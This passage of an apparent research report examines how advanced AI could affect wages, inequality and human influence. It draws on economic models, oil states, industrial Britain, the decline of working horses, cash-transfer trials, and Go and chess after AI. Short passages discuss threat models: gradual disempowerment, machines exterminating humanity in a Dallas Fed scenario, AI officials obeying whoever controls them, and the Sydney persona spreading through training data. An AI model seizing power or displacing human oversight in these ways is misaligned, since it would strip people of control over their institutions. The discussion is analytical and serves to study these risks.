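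The 20 and 5 years are assumptions. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that they correspond to the upper and lower ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI. The more useful result is that, in three of the four scenarios, wages fall while there is still some work that only people can do.

One objection is that employers do not automate a task as soon as a machine can do it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for many of these jobs for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Wages would then have much longer to adjust than in the aggressive scenario. But the study covered systems built for particular jobs, and a general-purpose AI that could learn a new job from a description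 would be cheaper to install.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks where wages would end up. His two main assumptions are that computers can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps judging legal cases, is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it.

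Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may do some of it alongside them, or do supplementary work that is not worth automating. Either way, an employer will not pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work.

Suppose that replacing a translator takes 1,000 units of computing, and that each unit can produce goods worth $50 a year in some other use. The translator can then earn up to $50,000 a year. A million such workers are equivalent to a billion units of computing. If the economy also has a billion units of computing, labour receives half of all income. If computing grows to a trillion units, each worker still earns $50,000, but labour's share falls to about 0.1 per cent. In Restrepo's model, labour's share tends to zero in this way, though wages need not fall.

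Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. Thompson and colleagues reply that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from more of it. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Particular workers also face a risk while the software is still improving. If someone found a way to translate with half as much computing, and other work needed as much as before, the translator's wage would fall to about $25,000 unless she could do something else.

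The timing of any of this is hard to predict. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, the computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 of the world's roughly eight billion brains. He also cites a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make human labour negligible. Brains may be a poor guide to what AI needs, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less computing than a person. But Thompson and colleagues doubt that the supply of computing power will simply keep growing. They report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, though the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer.

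Restrepo's result describes an economic version of redundancy, in which many people might still work for a decent wage, but output would barely fall if they all stopped. That wage depends on Restrepo's assumption that competitive markets pay workers what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power and change how income is distributed, a possibility that the next section examines through history.

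### Owners and everyone else

If labour's share of income tends to zero, who receives the income depends almost entirely on who owns the machines. Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality spirals upward unless something stops it. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past, but *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, examines whether his claim could prove true in the future.

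The usual reason for thinking him wrong is that capital needs labour. When a factory owner buys more machines, he needs people to run them, so wages rise and each extra machine brings in less profit. If robots can run the machines, rising wages no longer cut into his profits, and he can reinvest those profits in more robots indefinitely without having to share the gains with workers.

Two hypothetical families live entirely on investments that return 10 per cent a year. One has $10 million and saves 90 per cent of its income. The other has $100,000 and saves 10 per cent, because it has to spend the rest. Their wealth grows at 9 per cent and 1 per cent a year. After 30 years the first family has about $133 million and the second about $135,000, so a gap of 100 to 1 has become nearly 1,000 to 1. Both families are richer than when they started, but a third family that had only its labour to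 sell might have nothing.

The gap widens because the richer family saves more of its income. If both saved the same fraction and earned the same return, the ratio between them would stay at 100 to 1. Trammell and Patel also discuss the "privatization of returns", which could widen the gap further if the most profitable AI companies stay off the stock market and ordinary savers cannot buy their shares.

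The argument requires machines to replace labour almost completely. If a few essential human tasks remain, workers could keep most of the income, as in Aghion and colleagues' simulation. The argument also assumes that property rights survive. A government could tax the richer family, and a superintelligence with other goals might not respect anyone's shares. Jones is more optimistic about taxes. His slides observe that if AI changes everything, there would be an enormous amount to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. But he doesn't show that the people who held this wealth would agree to give it up. Proposals for citizens' dividends, discussed later in this report, face the same problem.

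### What would stay scarce

Even if everything machines could make were divided equally, people would still compete for some goods. Suppose a hundred houses overlook a lake and a thousand families want one. If machines double every family's income, the families can all bid twice as much, the price doubles, and the same hundred families get the view. Building more houses by the shore would spoil the view. The view is scarce because of geography, but it is also a positional good if part of its appeal is that other people do not have it.

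Restrepo's steady wage would buy fewer such goods over time. His translator could buy as many manufactured goods as before, but she would be bidding for land against the owners of computing, whose incomes had grown a thousandfold. She could end up with a house full of excellent machines but far from anywhere she wanted to live. Thompson and colleagues argue more generally that Restrepo's results would hold without further limits only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour, and that his model leaves out positional goods.

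Scarce energy could be a more serious problem than scarce lake views, because everyone needs energy. Data centres and households draw on the same electricity, and solar panels may compete with crops for land. If a machine can turn a unit of energy into something worth more than a household can afford to pay for that unit, the machine's owner will outbid the household. Heating could then become more expensive for people on fixed incomes, even in a much richer world. Better solar cells or fusion power might keep energy cheap for a long time, but a growing machine economy would also use more energy.

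Attention is limited in another way, by the number of hours a person is awake. AI could supply endless conversation and new songs every minute, which would make each hour of a listener's time more sought after. A fan who wants to meet a particular singer would still need the singer to agree. Jones suggests in his slides that people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as music and sport. These could employ many people, but they would also create new winners and losers.

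Some of this competition matters less than it seems. People can share a lake by making the shore a public park, and a school can let children take turns being captain. People can also be ranked in more ways, so that someone who will never be a great chess player may be the best in town at growing leeks. But however many robots there are, few people can be the best at anything that everyone admires.

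### The Dallas Fed chart

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Wynne and Derr, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plotted US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and four scenarios to 2050. One continues the historical trend of about 1.9 per cent growth a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. In the third, a "benign" singularity, machines become able to produce everything and GDP per person rises steeply. In the fourth, a singularity in which malevolent machines exterminate humanity, GDP per person falls to zero.

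Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that the chart spread quickly among investors and policymakers. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complains that neither of the extreme lines rests on a model, "a regression, or even a spreadsheet". He is right, but Wynne and Derr called both lines hypothetical and wrote that there was little empirical evidence for giving either much weight.

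They preferred the line with the extra 0.3 points a year, which would make people only about 3 per cent richer than the trend after ten years, and a few thousand dollars a head richer in 2050. The 0.3 is the low end of a range from economists at Goldman Sachs, who estimated a possible boost of 0.3 to 3 points, with a median of 1.5. Daron Acemoglu, whom Jones and Tonetti cite, expects an even smaller boost of under 0.1 points a year over the next decade, measured by output per unit of labour and capital combined.

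GDP per person is also a poor measure for both extremes. The line for the benign scenario would rise just as steeply if one family owned all the machines and everyone else had nothing. After extinction, GDP per person would be undefined rather than zero, because there would be no people to divide by, and any surviving machines might go on producing more than humanity ever had.

### American figures so far

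American figures show no clear economic take-off so far. Nordhaus's first test is whether productivity is accelerating, but in 2025 Wynne and Derr described productivity growth as sluggish since the financial crisis of 2007–09. In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues judged that AI had affected the labour market relatively little overall, although people were using it much more.

Labour's share of income has fallen, which fits models in which capital gains at labour's expense. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and Korinek and colleagues use 60 per cent for 2026. But that fall came before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed globalisation and changes in market structure as well as technology.

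Korinek and colleagues, writing for a research institute at Anthropic, make a more direct comparison by running one model with three sets of assumptions about AI up to 2030. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and in the substantial one it is 8.3 per cent higher. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher and growing by 15 per cent a year, but labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent and nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher in that scenario than they would be without AI, because the model leaves out robots.

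The three scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so figures for 2026 cannot be used to distinguish them. Korinek and colleagues say that the muted effects so far are consistent with both modest change and the beginning of something extreme. Their model cannot produce a singularity, so it cannot be used to judge whether one might come later. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, because businesses first had to reorganise around them.

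The worked example shows that automation could have little visible effect in its early years. If machines supply 1 per cent of tasks without limit in the first year, this share doubles every year, and the elasticity is 0.5, output is only about 4 per cent higher after three years. That would be easy to miss in an economy that was already growing. Output has nearly tripled after seven years, and in the eighth the machines can do everything. The statistics for the first three years would be the same if automation had stopped for good in the third.

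## What history shows when people are needed less

Economic models can show how income might shift from workers to owners, but they mostly leave out what the owners would do with their new power. In a few historical cases, rulers or employers came to depend less on the people below them. None involved machines that could do every job, but they give some idea of what happens to people's income and influence when others need them less.

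### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the world without any AI system seizing it. People now influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because these systems can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

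Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and most consumers get their money from working. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, so they have to do the same. Students and employers then stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, which makes the next replacement easier. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what households want and more reason to make what AI-run businesses buy, such as computing equipment. Strikes achieve little if AI can do the strikers' jobs. People might still grow richer through shares or benefits while having less say in economic decisions. In the worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

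Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him. In August 1991 Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. A government with automated forces would not face such refusals, and AI surveillance might let it stop protests before they began. If it also drew its revenue from AI companies, it would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws that few people could understand.

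Culture depends on people to hold beliefs and customs and pass them on. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems can also write, recommend and learn from one another's output, so a harmful idea might spread without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make an unrelated company's model adopt the character. Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining, so it is only a partial example of an idea spreading without them.

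These systems can keep each other in check, as when a government regulates an industry, but an industry can also influence the government and the public. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Even a well-meant remedy in one system can weaken people's position in another. If a government replaces lost wages with benefits paid from taxes on AI, citizens are safer from the market but more exposed to political decisions, because they depend on the government for their income and no longer fund it.

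This could happen without anyone planning it, as each firm, official and user chooses what works best at the time. Kulveit and colleagues describe these incentives persuasively but do not measure their strength, so the scenario could be broadly right and still take centuries or stop halfway.

### Selection and the intelligence curse

In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued more generally that competition might lead evolution to keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about.

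Suppose two kinds of digital mind start out equally common. One spends everything it earns on copying itself and its numbers grow by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on music and friendship and its numbers grow by 9 per cent. After a century the first kind outnumbers the second by about 2.5 to 1, and after five centuries by nearly 100 to 1. Once energy or space runs short, the second kind may be crowded out altogether, even if no one is hostile to music. In a later book Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for the extreme result, a thriving civilisation with no consciousness left in it.

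This works only if the things people value are a handicap. Humans also evolved under competition, and they came to enjoy music and friendship, perhaps because both helped them cooperate. But digital minds might cooperate in ways that involve no enjoyment, so the human precedent is only mildly comforting. Bostrom argued that in some circumstances only worldwide agreement on rules that changed which traits succeed could prevent this. One such rule would be a heavy tax on copying, but a country that refused to levy it could outgrow the rest.

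*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a threat from powerful people and organisations. States and companies have looked after ordinary people partly because they needed their work, and AI could remove that incentive. Some humans may stay firmly in charge in this scenario, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could leave even the owners of AI following the market wherever it went.

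Drago and Laine do not think the curse is inevitable. Among other remedies, *The Intelligence Curse* proposes building AI that makes workers more capable and, later, giving everyone AI that is aligned to them personally. But an employer who can buy a system that does a whole job has little reason to pay for one that helps a person do it. Somebody would have to subsidise the systems that help workers or restrict the ones that replace them.

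### Oil states

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the idea that oil and mineral wealth harms the countries that have it. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets much of its revenue from abroad, usually by selling oil, and needs only a few people to produce that revenue. Such a government can fund itself without most of its citizens' work, so it is the closest existing parallel to a government funded by AI profits.

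Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and past government. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale because of its oil. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Farming employs many people, and the proceeds usually go to private sellers before the state receives any. We would expect this difference between oil and crops if rulers give people a say because they need them.

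Ross found some evidence that oil money hinders democracy by letting a government keep taxes low, buy support and spend more on its army. But when he added taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17 per cent, and the influence of taxes on democracy faded within two or three years. The popular idea that people demand representation because they pay taxes therefore seems to explain a modest part of oil's effect.

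Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the whole finding in 2011. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. They found no general tendency for oil to hold back democracy. Ross himself had reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he made this kind of comparison.

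Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that both sides were partly right. Foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found no strong evidence of a curse before then. After 1980, however, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Lall reanalysed the data with a different method for handling missing values and also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. This timing makes sense, because oil can free a ruler from depending on his subjects only if he gets the money. The question is still disputed, though, because O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect.

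In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries were becoming more democratic in those decades anyway, but after 15 years these oil producers had gained an average of about 9 percentage points more than the general trend. Government revenue fell after the peak, and protests for democracy became more common. People seem to have regained some influence when their rulers could no longer manage without them.

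There are important exceptions. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Norway was a democracy well before it found oil, and its people still pay high taxes. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. It still holds competitive elections, though the American constitution also protects its democracy. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico both became democratic despite being major oil producers.

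Unlike a fully automated state, oil states still need some workers, and above all people to guard the ruler. The Gulf monarchies rely heavily on foreign workers but give them few rights, while citizens whose labour matters much less receive public jobs and generous services. Being needed evidently doesn't guarantee influence, and people who are not needed may still live comfortably. But the rulers have reason to keep their citizens content as long as an uprising or a disloyal army could overthrow them, and automated security forces might remove that reason.

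### Wages in industrial Britain

History offers more examples of employers who needed less labour than of rulers who needed fewer subjects. Economic historians have studied industrial Britain most closely, because machines there replaced huge numbers of hand spinners and weavers. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, or what wages could buy, rose by only 12 per cent. Friedrich Engels described the resulting misery in 1845, just as it was beginning to ease. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

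Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth. He attributes this to the new technology, which needed a lot of capital when capital was scarce and therefore very profitable. Owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital, and wages then rose in line with output.

Other historians read the period differently. Gregory Clark thinks workers gained more than capitalists did. The think tank ITIF (2020) reports that Nicholas Crafts found a much smaller gap for an earlier period, with GDP per worker rising by 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and wages by 12 per cent. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts also argues that labour's share of income changed little. Wages can keep up with the value of what workers make and still buy less than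 expected if food and other things workers need rise in price faster than what they produce. On this view, early industrial Britain is a poor example of machines taking income from labour.

Even on Allen's gloomier figures, wages recovered before the reforms of 1867 and 1884 gave most working men the vote. Political rights therefore cannot explain the start of the recovery. Employers needed people to run the new machines and to do the jobs that came with railways and growing cities. Workers became more valuable before they gained the vote, which fits the claim that being needed brings influence.

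The recovery might not happen again with AI. A power loom could weave but couldn't mend itself or keep accounts, so people still had plenty to do. If AI can learn the new jobs as quickly as people can, more investment will produce more AI workers and may not raise wages. The earlier recovery also came too late for many of the people who were harmed, because a pause of 60 years is longer than a working life.

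A similar pause has happened more recently. Allen (2021) reports in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* that average pay in the United States has risen very little since 1973, while output per worker has kept growing. Allen thinks pay falls behind when a new economic system displaces an old one, as when factories displaced cottage workshops and services later displaced factories. If so, a rapid change to an AI economy would probably start with another pause, even if people eventually found new work.

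### The fall of the working horse

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour would become less important, just as horses had. The historian Gregory Clark gives figures for horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules on its farms in about 1920 and about three million by 1960.

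Machines increased the demand for horses for most of the nineteenth century. Railways took over long journeys, but they brought so many more goods and passengers to the stations that towns needed more horses to carry them onward. Anyone judging by the previous hundred years would have been optimistic about horses in 1900, but motor engines then took over the remaining journeys and the ploughing. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer covered the cost of their feed. Human wages could fall below the cost of living in the same way if machines competed with people for land and energy as well as for jobs.

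The comparison with horses is weak in other ways. Horses were useful mainly for their muscle, whereas people have been able to move from muscular work to skilled and sociable work. Horses also couldn't vote, buy anything or own shares in the companies whose machines replaced them, and their owners decided how many to breed. People who lost their wages would still have their property and political rights, at least at first.

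The United States still has around seven million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding them and like their company. Many are better fed and less tired than the cab horses of 1900. People can still want an animal they no longer need, but its owner decides where it lives and when it dies. Vinge's comfortable humans would be in much the same position, because the godlike slaves attending them would really be in charge.

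### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Unlike Leontief, Keynes thought people would eventually welcome the decline in work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he warned of "technological unemployment", in which people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he considered this temporary. Within a hundred years, he thought, people could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because most of them would still want something to do.

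Keynes was right about output but wrong about hours. At the long-run American growth rate of about 1.9 per cent a year, output per person rises roughly sixfold in 96 years, within the four-to-eightfold range he predicted. Workers in Germany, who have some of the shortest hours in the rich world, average about 1,340 hours a year, or 26 a week across the whole year, including holidays. Americans average about 35. These averages don't reflect the extra years people now spend in education and retirement compared with 1930, which reduce the share of a lifetime spent working, but no rich country is close to the fifteen-hour week he predicted.

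If a 47-hour week supported a certain standard of living in 1930, and an hour's work now buys six times as much, the same standard should take about eight hours. Very few people choose to live that way, partly because they want things that did not exist in 1930, such as antibiotics and cheap flights. They also compete for houses in good areas, which cost more as everyone's income rises, and employers seldom offer eight-hour weeks at a proportionate wage. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, pointing out that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. This must be part of the answer, but many well-off people work long hours too.

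Keynes's mistake counts against the idea that plenty automatically makes people redundant. For most of the past century, an hour of human work became more valuable as machines improved, so people had good reason to keep working. His mistake is much weaker evidence about machines that could do the work without people, because someone whose labour was worth almost nothing could not choose higher earnings over leisure.

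Keynes looked forward to leisure with some dread. He wrote that solving the economic problem would deprive mankind of "its traditional purpose". The rich of his day already had the leisure he expected everyone else to gain, and he thought most of them had failed disastrously to make a good life with it.

### Ownership, votes and law

Economists often reply that people do not have to be needed if they own things. A family with shares in AI companies could live on the dividends when its wages disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who answers that owning wealth does not preserve power during rapid growth. He argues that the English landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting far ahead. Allen's figures fit this quite well. The real rent of land rose slowly through the nineteenth century but made up a shrinking share of national income, so landowners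 became richer but less important. Ordinary shareholders who wanted only comfort might accept the same outcome, but most people in the world own few shares or none.

Votes protect people who own nothing. Pensioners produce little, yet democracies pay them generously, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners also benefit from living among workers who are fond of them and expect to grow old themselves, and the officials and soldiers who carry out the law are citizens too. No country has tested whether votes would still protect people if nearly everyone depended on a state that needed almost none of them.

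The law has a similar weakness, because a court's ruling has force only if officials and police act on it. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, while an AI official might obey whoever controlled it. Engineers could try to build systems that refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do, but whoever commissioned them would have to want that, and someone else would have to be able to check that the systems did refuse.

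Another reply is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Yet millions of people who had lost their jobs but kept their votes would be well placed to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country which held back would fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. This pressure is real but limited. Many countries have kept expensive labour laws and welfare states for generations without being conquered or going bankrupt, though none of their rivals could expand its workforce by copying AI systems.

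In both the oil states and industrial Britain, people's position improved when others came to need them more. That could not happen if AI stayed cheaper than human labour at everything. People would then have to rely on protections they had set up while employers and governments still depended on them. Norway, for example, had universal suffrage by 1913, more than fifty years before it struck oil in the North Sea.

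## Experiments and studies of people freed from need or outdone by machines

History can suggest what happens to people whom others need less, but the effects of losing work can't be separated from those of everything else going on at the time. Experiments isolate such effects better because researchers give money or a job to people chosen at random and compare them with similar people who got neither. The closest available stand-ins for people living after a singularity are people who receive money without earning it and people whose best skill a machine has surpassed.

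### A thousand dollars a month

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied the OpenResearch trial, in which two charities gave 1,000 Americans an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, starting in November 2020. A control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, had low incomes and lived in Texas or Illinois. Their household income had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40 per cent.

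The payments led recipients to work a little less. Their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower than the control group's, and they worked one to two hours less a week on average. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

Participants also recorded whole days in 15-minute blocks on a phone app. Leisure grew more than any other use of time. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, and recipients spent about as much time with friends and family as the control group did. Recipients had more business ideas but did not clearly start more businesses. An extra hour or two a week is hardly enough to test Bostrom's idea of a culture of leisure, but the results give no sign that one would develop by itself.

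In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the control group. The difference shrank in the second year, and by the end recipients were slightly less satisfied, though the gap was small enough that it could be chance. Vivalt and colleagues point out that a one-year study might have reached a different conclusion. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when a reliable income may have been worth more than usual.

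These payments eased need without ending it. A thousand dollars a month doesn't go far in a household of three, the average size in the trial. Recipients also knew when the money would stop, and they did more to look for work in the final year. Somebody who expects to need a job in three years has good reason to keep the one she has, so a permanent income might reduce work more.

### Twelve hundred euros in Germany

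A German trial at about the same time had much better results. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, compared 107 people who got €1,200 a month for three years from 2021 with a control group of 1,580. When the trial began, all were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had below-average incomes. The money raised recipients' incomes by 46 to 110 per cent.

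Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the control group, enough to take someone from the middle of the group past about a sixth of its members. Mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations and people's sense of purpose by 0.25. Recipients spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends, saved over a third of the money and gave away 7 or 8 per cent. Eighteen months after the last payment, nearly all the gain in wellbeing remained.

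The result about purpose bears most directly on redundancy, but it is the least secure. Recipients' sense of purpose rose by only 0.12 standard deviations, and the rest of the difference came from a fall in the control group. More than two million people had signed up for the trial, so the fall may only reflect disappointment among those who missed out. Bohmann and colleagues reply that disappointment should also have harmed the control group's mental health, which stayed level. But recipients began with a slightly weaker sense of purpose, and the effect is only weakly significant without a correction for that difference.

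Bohmann and colleagues suggest several reasons why the Germans gained more than the Americans. Each German recipient controlled the money alone, whereas most Americans had to share it. The Germans were also less poor and had health insurance, so they could spend the money on changing their lives. They also kept working, which may benefit people in ways other than pay.

This last reason is the weakest. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found no change in employment among the same recipients. But there were so few recipients that the estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, wide enough to include a fall as large as the American one. Weekly hours fell by about 1.3 in Germany too. The two trials differ in so many other ways that nobody can say which difference mattered.

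About 94 per cent of the German recipients were working for pay when the trial began, so they learned what it is like to have a job without depending on it entirely. That seems to be very pleasant, but it is close to the opposite of redundancy, because their employers still needed them.

### Lottery winners

Lottery winners keep their money, which avoids one weakness of the cash trials. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared players only within groups where chance alone had decided the size of the prize.

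Lindqvist and colleagues found that each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the effect did not fade with time. The winners seem to have been more satisfied mainly because their finances were better. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could not be distinguished from zero, so the money did not clearly make winners feel better from day to day.

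The German effect also looks large next to the Swedish one. Each German recipient got €43,200 in all. On the Swedish estimate, that should raise life satisfaction by less than 0.02 standard deviations, but the effect on the Germans' answers to a similar question about life as a whole was 0.35, roughly twenty times as much. Monthly payments may do more good than a lump sum, and the Swedes were older, about 60 on average, which may explain some of the gap. But small trials can easily overstate an effect by chance, so a larger repeat of the German trial would probably find a smaller effect.

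Few of the Swedes won enough to live on for life. Only eight of the prizes in the survey were worth more than $1 million. In an earlier study of Swedish lotteries, *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize. Most winners therefore kept working, in a country where nearly everyone else did too. A winner who stopped could still be proud of her past career, and nobody had told her that her work was worthless.

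### Marienthal and the loss of work

Unemployed people have plenty of free time, but they usually lose their income and standing too. In the best-known study of them, published in 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed at the start of the Great Depression. They found that people borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read and the library had dropped its fees. Men who filled in timesheets could hardly say what they had done between one meal and the next. Women who had lost jobs at the mill still had households to run, and their days stayed more structured.

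Jahoda later argued that, besides money, a job provides a timetable, contact with other people, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. Marienthal alone cannot show how much each matters, because its people were also desperately poor. The families coping best had nearly twice as much income per person as the most apathetic ones, so hunger and worry may explain much of the apathy.

An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh separated the effects of work from those of income. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, divided 745 people into three groups: one got a job, another got the same amount of money each week without working, and the third got neither. The job improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than the money did. Two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to carry on for a while without pay. In the 2021 version of the paper,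 Hussam and colleagues reported that the money alone did not improve wellbeing, even though each weekly payment was more than twice what people had in savings. They also found that men got most of the benefit from working.

Refugee camp residents resemble people in a redundant society more closely than lottery winners do, since they live largely on aid and have few chances to work. But life in a camp is hard and confined, and almost any organised activity might help residents. People with good homes and freedom to travel would have many more ways to fill a day.

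In 2020 the Austrian authorities began an experiment in Marienthal that guaranteed jobs to people who had been out of work for a long time. Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, found signs that participants' wellbeing, status and sense of inclusion improved even before they started work. In the updated paper (2025), they reported that taking part improved wellbeing but not physical health. Before starting work, participants did not yet have the timetable or workmates that a job provides. They may have been looking forward to the wages, but the early improvement also suggests that it matters to people that others have a place for them.

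Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. They became more satisfied with their lives, even though their days changed very little because they had not been working before. The most likely explanation is that people no longer expected them to look for work.

This is encouraging, because if machines did all the work, nobody would be expected to have a job, and much of the shame of unemployment might disappear. But the refugees benefited from working even though unemployment was normal around them, so shame seems to be a large part of what makes unemployment miserable but probably not all of it.

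### Go and chess after the machines won

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to human play afterwards, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a program stronger than any human to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own preferred move. They rated a decision as better when the gap between the two estimates was smaller.

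Professional Go players played markedly better after AI overtook them. They also made more moves that nobody had recorded in the same position before, and these were better than earlier new moves. Some of the improvement is probably imitation, because professionals now train with Go programs, and a test that uses a program to judge moves will favour anyone who copies one. Still, the players who kept playing learned a great deal from the programs.

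Lee retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with the Korean professional association, so the machine may not have been his only reason. The study by Shin and colleagues could not have picked up a retirement like his, because it measures only the moves of people who are still playing.

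Chess has done well by a simpler measure, the number of people who play. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the scientists Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, says that number is higher than ever. The website Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and tournaments have grown too, nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Membership figures include people who signed up once and never came back. Lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* also drew people to the game in 2020, but chess clearly did not collapse when computers overtook the best human players.

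It survives partly because its rules exclude machines. Consulting a program during a tournament is cheating, and organisers search players for phones. This fits Suits's definition of a game, since the players have agreed to give up the easiest way of winning. Employers have made no such agreement, so a railway company that needs a bridge will not reject a better design because a computer produced it.

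Kempes and Krakauer also mention Swiss watchmaking. Cheap and accurate quartz watches nearly destroyed the industry in the 1970s, but it recovered by selling mechanical watches that people admire for their ingenuity. This shows that buyers will pay for human skill that has no practical advantage. However, the industry's survival did not save most of its jobs. It employed about 90,000 people in 1970 and about a third as many by the mid-1980s.

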